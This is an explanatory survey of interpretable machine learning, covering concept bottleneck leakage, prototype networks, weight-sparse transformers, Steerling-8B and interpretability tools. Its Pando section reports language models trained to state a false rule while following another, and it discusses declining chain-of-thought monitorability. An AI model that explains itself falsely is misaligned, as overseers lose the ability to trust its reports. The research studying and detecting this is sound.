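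The bottleneck clearly helped when the researchers gave each species its own type of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint model was right 51.8% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary network. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one background.

To simulate corrections by an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Real gains would probably be smaller, because this assumes an expert who never makes mistakes. Corrections helped most in the independent models, whose label predictor had been trained on true concept values. One joint model with a small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when corrected. For the birds, the researchers also trained a joint model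 whose label predictor received probabilities instead of unbounded scores. It responded better to corrections, but without them it was less accurate than the version using scores (77.6% versus 80.1%). Evidently, the most accurate models were not the ones that used the concepts most like people would.

### How a concept score can carry extra information

Leakage is information that a concept unit passes on in addition to the concept it is named for. Suppose the score for "black wings" is usually about 0.90 for tanagers and 0.98 for crows. A person would read both scores as a confident yes. But the label predictor can learn that a bird scoring above 0.94 is probably a crow, using a difference in scores that has nothing to do with whether the wings are black.

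Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are named for. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then built a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also contains information about what kind of image it is. Joint training could not have caused the leakage, because the researchers trained the concept predictor before introducing the odd-or-even task.

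Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated concepts were present, but the model had units for only two of them. A model that used only the true values of those two could not exceed 75% accuracy, because half the time just one of them was present and the answer depended on the third, which was equally likely to be present or absent. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its two units had picked up information about the third concept.

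*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in the x-ray task. The researchers trained models with one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the predictor had an error of 0.80 and the independent model had an error of 0.79. The joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. Its single unit evidently carried information about the overall severity of the arthritis.

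An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that in a test with uninformative concepts, rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats rounded models as free of leakage by definition. The drawback, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), is lower accuracy.

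Rounding concept scores to yes or no is less effective when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and recording which side each image fell on. With one such concept, the yes-or-no answers predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy. With a hundred, accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 92.4% for unrounded scores. Each answer means nothing to a person, but together they narrow down where an image lies in that space. A set of yes-or-no concepts can therefore predict well even if none of them is relevant to the task.

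### Concepts chosen by language models

The original method requires people to label concepts in the training images, which is expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) automated this labelling and produced what it describes as the first high-performing concept bottleneck model on ImageNet. A large language model lists concepts that might identify each class, and CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, scores how well each concept fits each image. A new layer then learns to reproduce those scores from an existing network's features, and a sparse decision layer predicts the class from the reproduced scores.

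No person checks whether the phrases describe anything visible. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free model. Their own method uses an object detector that can search for whatever a phrase describes. In each training image, the detector looks for the concepts the language model proposed for that image's class. The method discards concepts the detector never finds and trains the concept layer on the rest.

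### The random-word test

In 2023 An Yan and colleagues found that a large enough set of randomly selected concepts could be almost as accurate as a carefully chosen set. Srivastava and colleagues proved why this can happen when both the concept layer and the decision layer are linear. Suppose the network has 512 learned features and each "concept" is a random weighted sum of them. With 512 such sums, a decision layer can almost certainly undo the mixing and reproduce any linear classifier on the original features. With fewer, the limit on the average squared error is proportional to the number of missing sums, so with 256 it is half what it would be with none.

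Training the concept layer doesn't remove the problem, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built linear concept models from strings of random letters and from terms in Roman law. Both exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues propose putting a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor, which stops the two layers from reducing to one. But Mahinpei's digit models already had nonlinear steps and still leaked.

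Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts the decision layer can use for each class, since a few random sums hold much less information than hundreds. They compared models at an average of five concepts per class:

| Concept layer | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random and untrained | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The limit separates real concepts from random ones on ImageNet but hardly does so on the bird dataset, where the random layer is 15 points more accurate than the label-free model and only seven points behind VLG-CBM. The bird network's features probably already separate the species so well that even random mixtures of those features are useful.

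VLG-CBM's own lead was also misleading. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced its concepts with random words and trained the model the same way. On the birds, it still came close to the original network's accuracy, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. This happens because, when labelling images, the method searches for a concept only in images of the classes the concept belongs to. If "jurisprudence" belongs only to tanagers, every image labelled with it shows a tanager, so its unit learns to detect tanagers. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because one unit is enough to identify each class.

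Srivastava and colleagues had also run a random control, but their random layer skipped the labelling step, so it could not reveal the leak. The stricter control changes only the words. Newer work, such as *Concept Flow Models* (2026), also uses random phrases as a baseline.

### Accuracy after controlling for leakage

De Santis and colleagues repaired VLG-CBM by searching for every concept in every image, which lowered its accuracy on birds to 69.1% at five concepts per decision. They then tried taking concepts from the features that an ordinary network had already learned. Their method, M-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate concepts. A language model that accepts images (GPT-4.1) names each candidate from example pictures, then marks whether the concept is present in each of up to about 1,000 images. The researchers train a new concept layer on these marks because they regard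 the name as only a hypothesis about what the autoencoder's unit represents.

The table gives accuracy at five concepts per decision, meaning that on average five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's logit.

| Dataset | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

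Accuracy falls by three to seven points. The loss is largest on skin lesions, where accuracy would matter most to a hospital. QPM lost about two points on ImageNet with five unnamed features per class, so requiring names may reduce accuracy a little more. The comparison is rough, because QPM retrains the extractor and the two methods count features differently. Naming and labelling ImageNet's 2,648 concepts cost about $420.

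Even in M-CBM, the names contribute little to accuracy when each decision can use many concepts. On the bird dataset, real concepts beat random words at three to five concepts per decision, but the two were about equally accurate at ten or more. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random words remain far better than chance even when each decision can use only a few.

### What the concept scores respond to

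A limit on the number of concepts doesn't ensure that a unit named "black wings" responds to wings. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the concept scores. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the eye was often important to predictions about other parts. Margeloiu and colleagues admit that saliency maps can mislead, but later tests that don't depend on such maps support the same conclusion.

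Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these tests, on the bird photographs, in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. To check how much the concepts could contribute, they first gave several classifiers the concepts that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while concept models trained on the same dataset commonly exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict upper limit, because the annotations contain mistakes and a network may detect differences in degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the gap is too large to credit to the concepts without further evidence.

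The labels are part of the explanation. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If most tanagers in the dataset have black wings, every tanager photograph is labelled as showing black wings, even if leaves hide them. These labels agree with the annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that detected only what was visible would therefore match the labels about 82% of the time, but the models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time and Koh's about 97%. A model can score that high only if it recognises the species and fills in its typical concepts.

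Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra information by training concept predictors limited to small patches of the image. They then tested how well a linear probe could identify the species from the concept scores. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the probe was right 72% of the time. When each score came from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, it was right 43% of the time, close to what the annotators' concepts support. Joint training raised this to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The networks differed in more than patch size, so the 29-point drop is only a rough measure of how much species information came from outside the patch.

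Small patches let the researchers see exactly where each score came from. With the species-wide labels, 80% of the scores for head concepts came from the right place, but only 18% of those for body concepts did. Many of the body scores came from the head instead, which is the easiest part to identify a species by. Labels for individual photographs reduced the problem but didn't solve it, with 59% of head scores and 46% of body scores coming from the right place.

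The researchers also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a visible score. When they blurred the body part that a concept describes, its score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A probe that used only the visible scores was right 70% of the time, compared with 77% for the whole model. The model's predictions therefore depend partly on information that is missing from the scores a user can inspect.

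This could make corrections unreliable. If the score for "black wings" depends on the shape of the head, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence about the head, so a birdwatcher who sets it to 1 after looking at the wings changes the evidence about the head instead. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, and they agree with other researchers that some leakage can be harmless, or even necessary, when the list of concepts is incomplete. But they object that papers credit the concepts with accuracy that may come from elsewhere.

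### Prototype networks

Prototype networks replace named concepts with examples. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It explains a prediction by showing a part of the new image alongside a part of a training image that it scores as similar.

The feature extractor turns an image into a grid of patches, each with its own list of learned features. A prototype is a list of the same length, which training ties to a patch from a real training image. The network calculates the squared distance $d^2$ between each patch and the prototype, then converts it into a similarity score:

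$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.40 and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.22. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the image, and a linear decision layer weights and adds these values. ProtoPNet's reported accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary networks.

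As with a sparse decision layer, the final sum is exact. But the network measures similarity by the distance between learned features, and two patches can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person. Norrenbrock and colleagues, whose QPM is a rival approach, conclude from earlier studies that people usually can't predict the similarity scores and that the explanations are therefore deceptive.

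One of those studies, by Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues in 2021, showed that crafted noise or the traces left by JPEG compression could lead ProtoPNet to make matches that made no sense to people. Another, HIVE, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2022, tested how well visual explanations help people judge a network's predictions. Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong, and the explanations did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A user can therefore accept a mistake because the pair of pictures looks plausible.

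In 2025, Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek built prototype networks that classified birds using only prototypes of cars. This shows that a network can follow every step of ProtoPNet's calculation and still make absurd comparisons, such as matching a wing with a bumper. They did this on purpose, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such matches.

Researchers have tried to repair the method, often by combining prototypes with named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues describe versions that add a training penalty to keep features aligned with image positions, use CLIP to guide the prototypes, or first divide the image into parts. They object that these methods encourage a prototype to use the right place but don't guarantee it, because a deep network's features at one position can depend on much of the image. Limiting features to small patches does guarantee the location,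 but their results with the birds' heads show that a score can come from a known patch and still depend on the wrong body part. Fixing the location also doesn't make the network's measure of similarity agree with a person's.

### What an accuracy match proves

When a concept model is as accurate as an ordinary network, that is poor evidence that accurate image models can be interpretable. It proves that the information needed for the task can pass through the concept layer, but not that this information consists of the named concepts. The deep network that computes the concept scores is as hard to follow as before, so if the names are wrong, the model is an opaque network with misleading labels.

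A low score is also hard to interpret. The 29-point drop on the birds, from 72% to 43%, doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses in general by using honest concepts, because the 112 concepts leave out much of what a birdwatcher would use. A longer list with better labels might recover some of the loss.

The x-rays are the best case for concept models, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade arthritis. Given the true values of all ten, a predictor in Margeloiu's experiments had an error of 0.16, so the concepts leave out little of what determines the grade. In Koh's tests, the independent model was about as accurate as the ordinary network, with an error of 0.435 against 0.441. In Margeloiu's tests with a single concept, the independent model usually did little better than the concept's true value allowed, so it seems to have leaked much less than the joint model. A clinic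 could use the independent model without losing accuracy on this task, though someone would still have to check that the score for bone spurs responds to bone spurs in the x-ray.

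## Can large language models be taken apart in the same way?

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, also ends in a linear layer, so it divides into a feature extractor and a decision layer just as exactly as a photograph classifier does. But the division explains less, because the last layer only chooses the next piece of text and most of the computation happens before it. To make the earlier layers readable, researchers have trained small models with almost all weights at zero and traced complete calculations in them, but these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Models with a layer of named concepts need much less computation and are nearly as accurate as ordinary models at classifying texts, but the layers below the concepts stay opaque. In a controlled test, several tools built to look inside ordinary models did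 not reliably help to predict their behaviour.

### One score for every possible token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a list of learned features $h$, and the final layer gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary a logit:

$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot h$$

Here $W_y$ is the row of weights for token $y$. Each token is a class, like "husky" or "wolf" in the photograph classifier, and the contributions of the learned features again add up exactly to its logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

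A language model makes one decision per token, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 decisions. Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to grant a loan, and it returns a paragraph refusing it. Every token in that paragraph has its own exact breakdown, but no single breakdown corresponds to the refusal. Many of the breakdowns are about grammar. The token that decided the refusal might be "unfortunately", which the model chose partly because of the tokens it had already written.

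Even for one token, the features that reach the last layer may already amount to the answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on Python code. When a list inside another list ends, this model has to write two closing brackets instead of one, and one of its late features is high only for nested lists. A breakdown of the last step would show only that the model wrote two brackets because its "nested list" feature was active, not how it counted the brackets several layers earlier.

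Researchers sometimes apply the model's final layer to the numbers in an earlier layer, to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. This method, the logit lens, resembles a linear probe but reuses the model's own final layer instead of training a new classifier.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Wong and colleagues made only the decision layer sparse, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the whole network sparse. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each unit could then connect to only a few others, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

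Researchers have tried the idea before on much smaller networks. In one experiment, they pruned a digit classifier to 539 weights, 2% of the original number, and it still recognised 90.5% of digits. But they learned little from a drawing of its calculation, which had more than 1,000 connections. They got a simpler drawing by leaving the first layer dense and displaying its weights as pictures, although that network kept 95% of its weights. The number of weights alone is evidently a poor measure of how readable a network is.

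Gao and colleagues measured readability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on-off switch to every node (a neuron, for instance, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to). A training procedure then set the switches to minimise

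$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes left on}$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. A node that is off doesn't go to zero but stays frozen at its average value over the training text. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well overall. The circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense model. When the researchers switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

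### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to follow completely. Python code can open a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the closing mark has to match. The first layer turns the opening mark into two numbers. One is positive for either mark and serves as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

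The next step uses an attention head, the component that lets one position in a text collect information from earlier ones. Every position has a key and a value, and the current position also has a query. The head multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values weighted by those shares. In this circuit the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value.

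Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text has five tokens, the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 1. The opening mark then gets $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 93%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.93 or −0.93. The final layer only has to predict a double mark when the output is positive and a single one when it is negative.

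The circuit for nested lists is less tidy but better shows why such an account is useful. One attention head gives every position nearly the same share of its attention, so it averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. With invented numbers again, the threshold might be 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold, and one gives 0.1, which is below it. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the second head misses the nesting. Someone who understands the circuit can therefore predict that the model will fail to close long nested lists correctly.

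Gao and colleagues found that the model makes this mistake even with nothing switched off. Dense models of similar ability make it too, which suggests that ordinary networks may count brackets in a similar way. As the circuit also predicts, stray open brackets in a comment before a flat list cause the model to close the list with two brackets.

These are the best cases. The researchers chose three tasks to study by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could find the bracket circuit without already knowing which task to look for. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes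 that also have other functions.

Freezing a node at its average is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter one would replace an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes in ordinary text, and swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter test.

A later study looked at single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The sparse models included a coding model from Gao's project, and the dense ones included Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

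### What sparse weights cost

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because of hardware. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they can't use that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but think this kind of sparse model can never become as efficient as a dense one.

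This is the strongest evidence so far that opaque models take less work to build. Hoadley's company could make a readable credit scorecard as accurate as a neural network by spending more effort on it. But a language model's accuracy depends heavily on how much computation goes into training it. If a readable language model costs a hundred times as much to train, a laboratory with a fixed budget will in practice get a much less accurate model than if it trained an opaque one.

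The experiments still don't show that accuracy requires opacity. Making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but reduced its ability. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both ability and readability. It is not known how far this continues. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and current language models have billions.

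### Named concepts for classifying and writing text

A concept bottleneck is easier to impose, since it changes only the end of the network. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built one to classify texts, much as the label-free models classify photographs. ChatGPT listed between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews, and a separate language network, instead of CLIP, scored how closely each text matched each concept.

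They compared it with RoBERTa, an ordinary language network trained on the same classification tasks. The middle columns differ only in whether the concept scores were corrected before training.

| Dataset | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
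| Encyclopedia topics | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the concept models match the ordinary network's accuracy to within about half a point. But the correction uses the true class labels to set a text's score to zero for every concept that ChatGPT listed under a different class. A favourable review that complains about the price, for example, gets zero for "overpriced". As with VLG-CBM, a unit can then learn the class instead of the concept. The correction raises accuracy by up to five points, so the uncorrected column may be a fairer measure of what the concepts themselves can do.

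Some evidence suggests that the names describe what the units detect. When Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" unit, 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them complained about the price. Crowd workers also rated how well a concept's name fitted the texts that activated its unit most. The ratings averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. That test has the familiar limitation of using only the top examples.

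Text generation is much harder to base on named concepts alone, because no list of concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer in Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The model could then have used only the unnamed units, so the researchers trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in those units, and trained the units to make the classifier fail.

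This gave people some control over what the model wrote. When they turned up the unit for a news topic, the model wrote about that topic 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. But the news model had only four named concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Grammar, facts and the choice of nearly every word had to pass through the unnamed units. A reader can therefore learn an article's topic from the concept layer, but the topic is only a small part of why the model wrote the article as it did.

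The text also became less fluent by the researchers' own measure, perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens. For Yelp reviews it was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for ordinary Llama 3 trained on the same data. This means the judging model gave each token an average probability of about 8% instead of 15%. Perplexity was also higher on film reviews and news, but slightly lower on encyclopedia entries. Sun and colleagues call the results similar, since broken text can score around 500. Dull, repetitive text can also have a low perplexity, so the measure doesn't show which model writes better.

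### Steerling-8B

Sun's team converted a finished language model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a model of the same size with concepts built in from the start. Guide Labs is a company, and nearly all the evidence about the model comes from its own measurements. Steerling fills in masked tokens block by block instead of writing strictly from left to right, but it also ends in a linear layer. Just before that layer, it splits its list of learned features $h$ into three parts:

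$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, adds up the contributions of about 33,000 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, does the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Since the last layer is linear, every logit splits exactly into the same three parts.

The parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so they would do so for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones. The split is informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest. To keep the remainder small, Guide Labs randomly dropped it during training and trained the unlabelled concepts to reproduce everything that the named ones missed.

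According to the company, concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to the model's logits, and removing the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84% includes the unlabelled concepts. If the named concepts contributed 1.0 to a logit, the unlabelled ones 3.2 and the remainder 0.8, the concept share would be 84%, but the named share would be only 20%. Anyone who wanted to understand the other 64% would have to work out what the unlabelled concepts respond to, as with the units of a sparse autoencoder.

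Steerling's average score on seven benchmarks was higher than those of LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023, although it used less computation. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, puts Steerling's average performance within about 10% of that of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The technical report includes a comparison more relevant to the trade-off. The company trained two types of language model with and without the concept layers, across a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layers made the models slightly less efficient, but the difference did not grow with scale. They account for about 4% of the parameters in Steerling, and the company expects them to fall below 1% in the largest models. If other groups confirm this, adding a named-concept layer to a large model will take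 little extra computation, unlike making its weights sparse.

The report also claims that the models became more interpretable with scale, because larger ones predicted the concept labels better and relied less on the remainder. But larger models are better at most kinds of prediction, so their improvement on the labels was expected and doesn't show that people find them easier to understand.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Part of this is wrong, because each concept's contribution enters the logits directly, so changing it changes the output. But the model computes the concepts from $h$, after all its other layers have run. Those layers may already have determined the next word from other information that is only correlated with the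 concepts. Guide Labs also acknowledges the risk of leakage. During training, it often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels, but did so less often as training went on, so the scores could still pick up extra information.

### Replacing parts of an existing model

Most language models in use have neither sparse weights nor named concepts. One approach to them is to replace their hardest parts with more readable imitations. A transcoder is a network that receives the same input as one of the model's layers and learns to reproduce that layer's output with a few active units from a large dictionary. A transcoder therefore describes what a layer does, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes only what the layer contains. For a layer with input $x$, the transcoder's account is

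$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i + e(x)$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $d_i$ is what that unit adds to the output, and $e$ is the error, the part that the transcoder fails to reproduce. If the replaced layers run without these errors, small differences in early layers affect the later ones, and the imitation may end up choosing a different token from the original.

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows, for one prompt, how much each active unit contributed to later units and finally to the logit of the chosen token. Gao and colleagues credit the method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in deployed models, whose abilities no weight-sparse model can match. They also note that general connections between units are noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt, and that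 the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

The string circuit shows why explaining attention matters. A graph that takes attention as given could show that information about the quotation mark travelled from the opening mark to the end of the string, but it would leave out the quote detector, which is why the head attended to the opening mark. Harish Kamath and colleagues later made progress on this problem, but according to Gao and colleagues the results are seldom simple, because concepts overlap across heads.

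Gao and colleagues tried a different replacement, a weight-sparse model trained alongside an existing dense one. At each layer, a pair of small networks translates between the two models' activity. The researchers changed the number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

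All of these are post hoc explanations in Rudin's sense, because the company keeps running the original model. They are good enough if they help people predict what that model will do.

### Hidden rules in 720 models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this by hiding known rules in language models. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used between one and four of the ten. Some copies also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false rule as their explanation, based on entirely different information, and some learned no explanation.

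The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one tool, and asked it to work out the rule. Another language model used GPT-5.1's rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows how often those predictions were correct.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
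| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explains itself truthfully, asking it works best. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching help. Gradients measure how strongly small changes in each input affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and relevance patching refines the same idea. Circuit tracing, which uses transcoders, scored 1.7 and 2.3 points lower than using no tool in two of the three conditions, though each figure in the table has a margin of about two points either way.

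Zhong and colleagues also looked at what the tools' scores depended on. In the car-buying models, whether a piece of information belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores. It accounted for only 2% in the logit-lens scores, where almost half of the variation came from which piece of information was being scored. The logit lens evidently detected that the text mentioned horsepower, but not whether the model used that information.

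The two tools that helped need access to the model's internals, but they trace each input's effect on the final decision through the whole network rather than dividing it into readable parts. A simple program with no internal access did almost as well. It used only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It took a vote among trees that fitted those decisions, and was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three conditions.

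This result is discouraging for methods that take networks apart, but it is limited. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders were ready-made for Gemma 2, so they may have had no units for rules that the researchers added afterwards. A language model, not a person, interpreted the tools' output. A tool that can't recover a decision tree from ten examples might also still be useful for other purposes, such as finding the formatting flaws that Smith and colleagues discovered with an autoencoder. Zhong and colleagues reply that a real audit would be harder than their test, so a tool that fails the test is unlikely to be enough for an audit.

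### Readable reasoning and the strongest models

The strongest language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read these steps, but they are part of the model's output and don't divide the network into parts. A model's text can also differ greatly from its computation. Some of Zhong's models followed one rule almost perfectly while confidently stating another. OpenAI has reported that chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well an observer can detect problems by reading the steps, fell in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model.

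Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to use their method to explain a frontier model fully or to train a readable one from scratch. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the hope that larger networks reuse the same circuits. Another option is to couple a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. They also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, accuracy on those tasks would require opacity.

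## What should researchers do differently?

Before settling for an opaque model, researchers should find out how much accuracy a readable one would lose on their own task. This takes time, sometimes that of scarce experts, and some philosophers argue that a well-tested opaque model is good enough for much of medicine and science. Researchers who work on deep networks should also test more strictly whether people understand them. They usually test accuracy far more strictly than understanding, and a few fairly easy checks would narrow that gap.

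### Start with a simple model

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree and adding complexity in steps. For additive models, component-wise boosting does this automatically. It starts with the same prediction for every case, then repeatedly adds a small term that depends on one input variable. Each time, it chooses the variable that reduces the error most. The analyst can see how much each addition improves accuracy and stop when the gains become trivial.

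According to the paper, a complex model is acceptable only if its advantage is "both significant and relevant". A gain of 0.2 percentage points over a million loan applications is almost certainly real and means 2,000 better decisions, but the lender may still prefer a model that its staff can read. A gain of three percentage points on 200 patients would matter a lot if it were real, but it amounts to six patients and could easily be luck.

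For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes a stricter rule that nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company could get around this rule by never looking for such a model. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that closes part of this loophole by requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

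Researchers should try more than one simple model, because ordinary training returns only one member of the Rashomon set (the models that are about equally accurate), and others may be easier to read. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, therefore considers it a mistake to assume in advance that interpretability will reduce accuracy. For small decision trees, Rudin's group has written software that lists the whole set. A doctor can then reject a tree that relies on an expensive test and choose another that is about as accurate. Nobody can produce such a list for deep networks, so researchers can only try several kinds of readable model and report how thoroughly they searched.

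### The cost in expert time

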